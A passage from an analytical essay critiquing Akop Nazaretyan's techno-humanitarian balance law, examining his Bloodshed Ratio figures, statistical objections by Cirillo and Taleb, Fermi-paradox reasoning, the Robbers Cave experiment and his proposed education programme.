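Nazaretyan said R should consist of the complexity of social organisation, the amount of information in the culture, and the cognitive complexity of the average person. These are all kinds of complexity rather than restraint. A society can have the first two without restraint, as Germany did in the 1930s, when it had an elaborate administration and a great scientific tradition. Nazaretyan could reply that the third component had collapsed under the emotions of the time, but somebody would have to measure it to establish that.

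### Counting the dead

The law has one consequence that can be put into figures. If restraint has kept up with technology, killing should not have grown along with the means of killing. Nazaretyan's measure, the Bloodshed Ratio, is the number of killings in a period divided by the population. For a whole century he added the victims of war (wv), of political repression (rv) and of everyday violence (ev), and divided by the sum of the world's population at the start, middle and end of the century:

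BR = (wv + rv + ev) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)

The table sets out his main figures, with the arithmetic completed where he left it out.

| Period | Kind of violence | Deaths | Population | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19th century (2009 article) | War | 35 million | 3 billion | 1.2% |
| 19th century (2017 article) | Opium Wars and Taiping rebellion only | 60–100 million | 3 billion | 2.0–3.3% |
| 20th century | War | 100–120 million | 10.1 billion | 1.0–1.2% |
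| 20th century, as stated | All | 400–500 million | 10.1 billion | 4–5% |
| 20th century, from three similar tolls | All | 300–360 million | 10.1 billion | 3.0–3.6% |
| A century at the rate of 2000–2010 | All | 50 million | 21 billion | 0.24% |

Nazaretyan's total for the twentieth century, 4–5 per cent of the population, is inconsistent with his statement in the same 2009 article that war, repression and everyday violence each killed about the same number of people. Three times the war toll is a little over 3 per cent, which is about 40 to 200 million fewer deaths. Even 3 per cent looks high, because for murder to have killed as many people as war, the world's murder rate would have had to average at least 30 per 100,000 people a year, more than four times the rate in 2010.

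The comparison with the nineteenth century is no more reliable. By Nazaretyan's 2009 figures, war killed the same share of humanity in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. By 2017 he had adopted Chinese historians' estimates of 60–100 million deaths in the Opium Wars and the Taiping rebellion alone, which made the nineteenth century two or three times as deadly as the twentieth. Revising the figures for China thus turned a stable rate into a steep decline. In Europe, by his count, war deaths instead rose from 5.5 million in the nineteenth century to more than 70 million in the twentieth.

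For the first decade of this century, Nazaretyan used United Nations and World Health Organization data showing about 500,000 violent deaths a year in a population of nearly seven billion. He called this rate, about 7 per 100,000 and lower than the suicide rate, a historical record of non-violence. The contrast with the twentieth century partly reflects different counting methods, because his figures for earlier wars include people who died of hunger and disease, while the 500,000 covers only killings. The International Rescue Committee estimated that the war in Congo caused 5.4 million excess deaths between 1998 and 2007, mostly from illness. Other researchers dispute that number, but including those deaths would roughly double the yearly toll.

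Nazaretyan thought that matters had worsened since 2011. He wrote that the longing for small victorious wars had spread from the United States and parts of the Muslim world to other regions, that leaders were less able to foresee consequences than those of the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments were abandoning international law. Later figures on war support his view. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, reported in 2025 that 61 conflicts involving a state had been active in 2024, the most in any year since 1946, and that organised violence had killed about 160,000 people. Homicides, however, fell from 468,000 in 2010, or 6.9 per 100,000 people, to 458,000 in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000, according to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. Adding the 2021 homicides to the 2024 deaths from organised violence gives roughly 7.6 violent deaths per 100,000, close to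 the record low he had celebrated, so the deterioration that worried him barely shows in his own index.

### Whether the figures can show a decline

Nazaretyan presented his calculations as one of several independent confirmations that violence had declined. He credited the sociologist Norbert Elias with first proving the decline with figures in the late 1930s, but Elias argued mainly from books of manners and the growth of states, and historians assembled the statistics later. Those statistics are the best support for the general idea. In western Europe, the murder rate fell from tens per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one in the twentieth century. Nazaretyan also cited the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that almost every kind of violence has declined.

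Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician, and Nassim Taleb, known for his work on extreme events, deny that the record of wars can support such a claim. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), they analysed 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The median conflict killed 40,000 people, but the average was over a million, because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a paper for a Nobel symposium on the causes of peace, they found an average of 136 years between wars that killed at least ten million people, and 252 years between those that killed at least twenty million. When each war's deaths are scaled up to today's population, the averages fall to 52 and 73 years. Seven decades without a third world war are therefore too few to show that the risk has fallen. They conclude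 that "we cannot say" whether the world has become more peaceful.

They also object to scaling by population, because it magnifies doubtful ancient figures. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people or 36 million, and the larger figure, which Pinker used, becomes about 430 million in today's terms. This warning applies fully to Nazaretyan, as his Taiping revision shows. Still, he is right to divide by population, because he is asking how likely a person was to die by violence.

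In 2018 Nazaretyan cited Taleb's paper "The 'Long Peace' Is a Statistical Illusion", but only in connection with a discussion of war at the Nobel Peace Institute, and he did not answer its argument. He could have answered it in part. The economist Michael Spagat pointed out that much of Pinker's book would stand even if its thesis about war were wrong, and the same applies to Nazaretyan's evidence on murder. Nazaretyan's law also doesn't require a decline in war deaths. Weapons became a million times more powerful while war went on killing about 1 per cent of humanity per century, and a level rate is consistent with Cirillo and Taleb's finding of no trend. But this reply doesn't help with nuclear war, the danger that concerned him most. A fall in murder is weak evidence about nuclear war, and Cirillo and Taleb note that we have records to study only because no such war took place.

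### What the law forbids, and how it works

A more basic problem is that Nazaretyan often inferred a society's restraint from its fate, taking survival as evidence that its restraint had matched its technology and collapse as evidence that it had not. For example, he wrote that "we have to assume" Neanderthal culture was in deep crisis when modern humans replaced the Neanderthals, although the nature of the crisis was unclear. He suggested that weak spiritual life had left them prone to uncontrolled aggression, or that they had damaged their environment by burning vegetation, and remarked that both explanations fitted the law. The law therefore rules out very little, since it fits either explanation and requires a crisis for which there is no direct evidence.

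Nazaretyan knew he needed an independent check, and said he had calculated the Bloodshed Ratio to provide one. But the ratio could also have stayed level or fallen because states became better at policing, as Elias's theory implies, or because trade made neighbours more valuable alive. Such a ratio does not show that poorly regulated societies perished.

Christian's questions about the evolutionary mechanisms concerned this last step. In his message on the Sociostudies page, he admitted that he had taken many years to understand the balance fully. His puzzlement was reasonable, because the texts differ about what selection acts on. In the 2009 article, selection favored neurotic individuals. In a parallel article, *On the Mechanisms of Moral Development in Evolutionary Historical Psychology*, Nazaretyan wrote that it favored groups in which such individuals prevailed. The second version is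 more plausible, since a timid person among armed bullies is a likely victim, whereas a timid group might outlast one whose members kill each other. But it works only if groups differed enough and exchanged few members, and biologists disagree about how often that happens.

Selection among later societies raises another difficulty, because a ruthless society may conquer a restrained neighbour before destroying itself. Nazaretyan's account of Europe suggests as much, since Europeans flourished while combining restraint at home with violence abroad. He says the Peace of Westphalia spared them most of their religious wars for two and a half centuries, during which they conquered much of the world "with fire and sword".

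Fear and negotiation, rather than selection, produced the restraint in Nazaretyan's best modern example. In the 1960s the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere and avoided using their weapons on each other, and none of them had to perish first. Selection needs many societies, some of which fail while others carry on, so it offers no protection to a single global civilisation that gets only one attempt. Foresight might protect it, but the law gives no reason to expect foresight to arrive in time.

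Few scholars have examined the law directly. In *The Techno-Humanitarian Balance and Modernity* (2020), the Ukrainian philosophers Alieksieieva and Bogachevska compared a model built on Nazaretyan's hypothesis with one built on the ideas of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on transhumanism and threats to human survival. They read Nazaretyan as holding that people and technology have different origins, so people must adapt to an alien environment and build restraints. They read Bostrom and other transhumanists as treating technology as part of human nature. Alieksieieva and Bogachevska reported that a test had proved the Bostrom-based model effective.

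They use the word "test", but the methods listed in their summary are comparison, modelling, analysis and synthesis, and it mentions no data and no prediction on which the two models disagree. They seem to have compared two philosophical pictures, and they preferred the one in which people and technology change together. Their reading of Nazaretyan is also doubtful, since he thought that humans had depended on tools from the start. Bostrom has long warned that dangerous technologies may arrive before the means to control them, which is close to Nazaretyan's fear. A society's weapons may develop faster than its restraint whether or not technology is part of human nature.

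A real test would have researchers measure R without knowing how long each society lasted. They could score a large sample of past societies, including short-lived ones, on specific restraints: courts that could settle feuds, limits on a ruler's power to start a war, and rules about prisoners, felling trees or grazing land. Others would score technology separately, by energy use and the killing power of weapons. The law predicts that societies with low R for their level of T broke down from internal causes sooner than the rest, even after allowing for size, climate and hostile neighbours. If they lasted just as long, the law would be wrong. The Seshat databank, which codes hundreds of past societies for features such as law and military technology, already has some of the needed data.

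The psychological component may be easier to measure, because leaders leave speeches and letters. In 1977 the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock scored the complexity of reasoning in governments' messages during international crises. They found lower scores in crises that ended in war, such as the 1914 crisis, than in those that ended peacefully, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The study is good evidence for Nazaretyan's claim that thinking becomes cruder before a disaster, though it rests on a handful of cases. It also covers only the weeks before a war, whereas his theory concerns moods that build up over decades, which nobody has yet scored.

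## Three possible futures and the search for a common cause

Nazaretyan did not claim to know what would follow the singularity, but he thought people's capacity for restraint would largely decide it. He called the turning point a polyfurcation, a moment when an unstable system can go in several directions. Nazaretyan (2010), in *Life's Meaning as a Global Problem of Modernity*, put the usual number of directions at about seven. Each leads to an attractor, a lasting state or course that the system settles into. By 2018 he had grouped the possibilities under three attractors.

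### Decline, standstill or a cosmic stage

The "simple" attractor is a decline that leaves Earth as lifeless as the Moon or Mars. Nazaretyan thought this could take anything from several days to millennia and need not begin with a world war. He imagined a slide back to medieval conditions and beyond, which most people would hardly notice.

The "horizontal" attractor is a long standstill. In 2017 Nazaretyan compared it to Hegel's end of history and admitted that its details were hardly imaginable. A year later he described it as a withdrawal into virtual reality, which might last a long time before the "escapist civilization" decayed. Yet he also wrote that he had once hoped virtual battles would be vivid enough to drain off people's aggression. He never explained how a society could have enough virtual reality to stay peaceful but not so much that it stopped developing.

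His colleague Panov took the standstill more seriously. By Nazaretyan's account, Panov expected history to reach a plateau, with politics, war and scientific progress left in the past. Nazaretyan answered that any plateau must end in collapse, but his own theory does not require this. A living system can stay out of equilibrium without growing more complex. Horseshoe crabs, for example, have kept much the same body plan for hundreds of millions of years. *Book review* (Korotayev, 2008), which covers one of Nazaretyan's Russian books, also rejected the "Doomsday" reading. Korotayev thought the great transition had begun in the late eighteenth century and would probably be complete within decades.

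The "vertical" attractor is a move from a planetary to a cosmic stage, in which intelligence begins to influence events far beyond Earth. Nazaretyan refused to call this an improvement. He wrote that progress has always been "just an alternative to the system's destruction", and this time it would involve a change in the mind's physical basis, perhaps through "man-machine structures". He expected conflict between the artificial and the natural, and a rethinking of life, death and immortality. He judged success by whether complex, intelligent life continues, so a future could succeed even if people alive today would find it horrible or would not recognise its inhabitants as their descendants.

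Machine intelligence appears in these articles mainly at this point, as part of an altered human mind. Nazaretyan also listed robotics among the technologies that fanatics might misuse, but he did not work out how anyone would control an AI system that pursued its own goals. He knew of work on this as a separate problem. The collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Amnon Eden and three colleagues, has parts on artificial superintelligence, concerns about it, and posthuman superintelligence. Nazaretyan (2014) reviewed the book for *Minds & Machines* and cited it in 2018.

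The gap matters because his balance law concerns the restraint of the people who use the tools. An independent AI system would be a tool that also makes decisions, so its owners' restraint might not be enough. Someone could extend the law by asking whether the system's own restraint keeps pace with its power. But Nazaretyan explained human restraint by fear, culture and the collapse of societies that lacked it, and none of these would necessarily affect a machine.

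### The argument from a silent sky

Nazaretyan looked for evidence about these futures in the apparent absence of other civilisations. The puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked around 1950 where everybody was. Nazaretyan's answer combines several claims:

1. No law of physics sets an absolute limit on what intelligence can control.
2. Life has evolved on many planets, and every possible course of events happens on some of them.
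3. A civilisation that reached the cosmic stage would produce effects we could notice.
4. Astronomers have found no such effects.
5. So almost every civilisation has failed before reaching that stage, or none has got far enough yet.
6. The usual cause of failure is that power outruns self-control.

Nazaretyan called the result a "universal natural selection" of planetary civilisations. Very few would pass, perhaps only one, and the rest would be waste products of evolution. He suggested the psychological cause as a possibility, and in 2010 he allowed that every civilisation might still be too young.

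Nazaretyan's case for the absence of physical limits relied on Deutsch and on the psychology of problem-solving. He cited Karl Duncker, who showed in the 1930s how people get stuck by taking some feature of a problem as fixed. In Duncker's best-known task, people must attach a candle to a wall, and many fail because they see a box of tacks as a container and don't think of using it as a shelf. Nazaretyan inferred that an uncontrollable constant in one model becomes a variable in a richer one. But people who rethink the box are correcting a mistaken assumption, which doesn't show that a law of nature can be removed. Deutsch's point that known physics leaves room for life to affect the stars is more defensible, and it is enough for Nazaretyan's purpose because a civilisation would not need unlimited power to be visible from a distance.

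The claim that all possible events happen is much weaker. Nazaretyan defended it by citing the periodic table, whose gaps chemists went on to fill, and physicists' searches for particles that theory allows. But the possibility that a particle exists is only a reason to look for it, and such searches often fail. Physicists have looked for magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole, since the 1930s without a confirmed detection.

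Whether a possible event happens depends on how many chances it gets. If each of N planets independently has a probability p of producing some outcome, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

Among ten billion planets, an outcome with a probability of one in a billion per planet is practically certain to occur somewhere, while one with a probability of one in a trillion has about a 1 per cent chance. Nobody knows this probability for a technological civilisation, so the principle assumes what astronomers are trying to find out. In an infinite universe, every outcome with a fixed positive probability would occur somewhere, but most likely too far away for us to see, and then we could learn nothing about it from a silent sky.

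Nazaretyan's belief that meteorites brought life to Earth partly substituted for the principle. He thought life had probably arisen only once and then reached every suitable planet in the Galaxy within some 200 million years. That would supply many starting points, but it is also speculative. Rocks travel from Mars to Earth, but a rock that leaves one planetary system has very little chance of landing on a planet in another.

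Even if many civilisations have vanished, we cannot tell why from the silence, because asteroids, a changing climate or exhausted resources would produce the same silence as war. Nazaretyan took the psychological cause from human history and applied it to alien minds, about which nobody knows anything. The silence is therefore poor evidence for his theory of restraint. It would still be worrying if biologists found that intelligent life arises easily, because the obstacle would then more probably lie ahead of us.

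There are several rival explanations. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), accounted for the uncertainty in each step from planet to civilisation and found a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. Robert Stern and Taras Gerya (2024) argued that advanced life needs oceans, continents and hundreds of millions of years of plate tectonics, and that few planets have all three. Daniel Mills and colleagues (2025) disagreed with the usual argument for rarity, suggesting that intelligence like ours may need no improbable steps and may appear once a planet's environment permits it. Other civilisations may also exist undetected. Jason Wright and colleagues (2018) compared the radio searches so far to examining a small swimming pool's worth of water from all of Earth's oceans.

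### Why people have needed enemies

Nazaretyan's fear about Earth's future rests on his account of how groups hold together. He argued that people have kept the peace within a group by directing aggression outwards, and that having a shared enemy has also given their lives a purpose. He called any worldview that unites people in this way an ideology, whether its sacred symbols were gods, the nation, the working class, democracy or the market.

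In Nazaretyan's account, the group people call "us" has kept growing. Hostile Stone Age bands combined into chiefdoms, where people learned to meet strangers without trying to kill them. City-states and empires took in more peoples, world religions spread across imperial borders, and nations and classes later took over much of the loyalty that Europeans had given their churches. Each larger group still had outsiders to oppose. When an ideology spread so widely that it ran short of outsiders, its followers divided into hostile sects.

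Nazaretyan thought that uniting against a common enemy had reduced violence within groups and even helped moral development. It had become suicidal only because technology was erasing the lines between war and peace and between weapons and ordinary tools. This is his idea of delayed dysfunction applied to loyalty. He concluded that meaning in life had become "the nucleus of the 21st century global agenda", ahead of energy or food, because he thought new technology could overcome material shortages.

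He also held that long periods without real or potential wars leave people bored and nostalgic for "new demons". Sweden may be a counterexample, as it has not fought a war since 1814 and its people do not seem nostalgic for war. Nazaretyan could reply that Swedes have lived with potential wars, and he mentioned their government's 2017 decision to bring back conscription. But almost every country faces a potential war, so this reply makes the claim very hard to test.

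People may rely less on ideology to give their lives meaning than Nazaretyan supposed. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 advanced economies in 2021 what made life meaningful, family ranked first in 14. Nazaretyan, however, was asking about "strategic" meaning, a purpose that goes beyond one's own life and can unite millions of strangers. Love of family does not obviously provide that, and leaders have often used it to recruit soldiers.

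### Evidence for a common cause

Nazaretyan proposed replacing the common enemy with a common cause, a joint effort against natural disorder or the effects of people's own thoughtlessness. He wrote in 2018 that social-psychological experiments had shown that this works. He cited one study, the Robbers Cave experiment, which Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran at a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954.

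*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes an experiment with 22 healthy, well-adjusted boys, aged about eleven, who were chosen because they had similar backgrounds and had never met. The researchers posed as camp staff and divided the boys into two groups, later called the Rattlers and the Eagles, which at first had no contact. Each group developed its own leaders and rules. The researchers then set the groups against each other in contests that only one side could win, until the boys were trading insults and raiding each other's cabins.

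In the last stage, the researchers tried to end the hostility. Shared meals and films did little to reduce it. They then introduced "superordinate goals", which both groups wanted badly and neither could reach alone. The boys dealt with a failed water supply, pooled their money to see the film *Treasure Island* and, according to the science video publisher JoVE, worked together to start a truck. Hostility fell over the series of tasks. At the end of the contests, fewer than one in ten of the friends the boys named were from the other group. By the end of camp, the figure was about a quarter for the Eagles and over a third for the Rattlers.

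The result supports Nazaretyan on an important point, because Sherif and colleagues had considered uniting the boys against a common enemy but rejected the idea, saying it "implies intergroup conflict on a larger scale". Still, the staff blamed the water failure on vandals, so even that task came with a hint of an outside enemy.

Later critics cast further doubt on the experiment. Michael Billig argued in 1976 that the camp really contained three groups, the most powerful being the researchers, who arranged both the quarrel and the peace. Gina Perry, in *The Lost Boys* (2018), described an earlier attempt by Sherif, in 1953, which he abandoned when the boys stayed friends and began to suspect the staff. In a 1983 study, Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer watched British sea scouts who already knew one another compete at camp, and found little of the hostility that Sherif had reported.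 Their finding suggests that rivals who know each other need not become enemies, which is encouraging for peace. But these studies all involved small groups of children over a few weeks, and no outside authority can set humanity a task that it cannot ignore.

Nazaretyan's other evidence is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed after the crises over Berlin and Cuba. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He saw it as a new kind of coalition, held together by a "faceless" threat. France and China refused to sign, but France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980.

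The treaty shows that enemies can act on a shared danger, but not that they can do without enmity, because the two blocs went on opposing each other and tested more bombs underground. It was also aimed partly at outsiders, since American and Soviet leaders both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb, and in 1963 President Kennedy's government asked Moscow about possible action against China's programme. Nazaretyan acknowledged that the rivalry had moved into local wars. In 2010 he estimated that these wars had killed up to 50 million people, and in 2018 he put the figure at up to 25 million. The eradication of smallpox, to which both superpowers contributed, would have been a better example of a cause with no human opponent.

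Nazaretyan himself suspected that "both human and perhaps 'post-human'" intelligence needs the image of an enemy, and that sport, art and games satisfy this craving only for a while. To him, the mind seemed to contain a self-destruction programme. He attributed the craving to the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion. A person joined to a machine would keep those structures, but a mind without them might not need an enemy, so his reasoning does not cover every kind of post-human.

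He countered this pessimism with the work of Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist who found in Central Asia in the 1930s that adults without modern schooling did not recognise geometric figures or reason from premises in the supposedly universal way. If such habits of mind come from culture, perhaps the need for an enemy does too. But Luria studied perception and logic, not group loyalty. In experiments that Henri Tajfel and colleagues published in 1971, schoolboys favoured their own group even when the division was trivial and they had nothing to compete for. Favouring one's own group is milder than hating another, but it seems to arise very easily.

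By 2017 Nazaretyan had become more pessimistic about civilisation's prospects. The British astronomer Martin Rees had written in *Our Final Century* (2003) that civilisation had no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. Nazaretyan reported that he had once agreed, but that 50:50 "now looks too optimistic" because of the turn in world politics since 2011. He gave no new figure. Both men's estimates were personal judgements, and they may have covered different outcomes, since Nazaretyan's included the chance of civilisation going on to influence the cosmos.

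### The education programme

Nazaretyan proposed an international network of clubs and public universities to teach that humanity shares one future. He suggested the Global Challenges Foundation and UNESCO as sponsors, and wanted the International Big History Association, Singularity University (a Silicon Valley institution founded in 2009) and his own centre to help prepare the materials. Teachers would use films and games as well as lessons, and adapt them to local religions and levels of schooling. He thought half a year would be enough to organise the project, and that the full campaign would start a year later.

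The syllabus has three parts. Students would begin with megahistory and learn how their bodies and minds came out of cosmic evolution. They would then study human history as a contest between technology and self-control, including the thinkers who had imagined solidarity without enemies. One of these, the nineteenth-century Russian writer Vladimir Odoyevsky, advised asking how any event might be useful to humankind, then to one's country, then to friends and family, and finally to oneself. In the last part, on possible futures, students would learn why no nation can have a separate future and do exercises to build a sense of purpose that needs neither an enemy nor a god. Nazaretyan also wanted trainers to appeal to politicians' ambition by persuading them that the first to campaign on humanity's common future would win support.

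This is a modest answer to such a large danger, and the experiment he cited is evidence against part of it. Sherif and colleagues chose not to correct the boys' stereotypes with information because earlier research had found it "relatively ineffective in changing attitudes". They relied on shared work towards something the boys already wanted, without lectures or organised discussions. Nazaretyan's exercises might come closer to that, but a course about the cosmos does not give rival nations a task they must do together.

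The programme is even less suited to the danger he took from Bill Joy, an American computer engineer who warned in 2000 of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", which Nazaretyan shortened to "knowledge-enabled destruction". As genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics become cheaper, small groups and even individuals may acquire powers that once belonged to states. Education could reduce the number of people who want to use these powers, but it would have to reach almost everyone. If it failed with only one person in a million, about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion would still want to use them, and a few might be enough to cause mass destruction. Nazaretyan also blamed the spread of education for making destructive means easier to obtain.

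Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. Nazaretyan replied that societies which reject a technology gain only local and temporary relief, and leave themselves defenceless against outsiders. Nazaretyan had gone further in the book that Korotayev reviewed, calling appeals for disarmament mostly counterproductive, which Korotayev described as "a very risky statement". By 2010 Nazaretyan acknowledged that such campaigns had tactical value because they made people aware of the threat.

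That concession is too small, because the test ban, his favourite example of a common cause, worked by forbidding something. Limits on access do not require everyone to become wise. Governments can guard nuclear material, and companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. Such controls are imperfect and need cooperation between states. Nazaretyan's programme might make that cooperation easier by making education more cosmopolitan, but it could not replace the controls.
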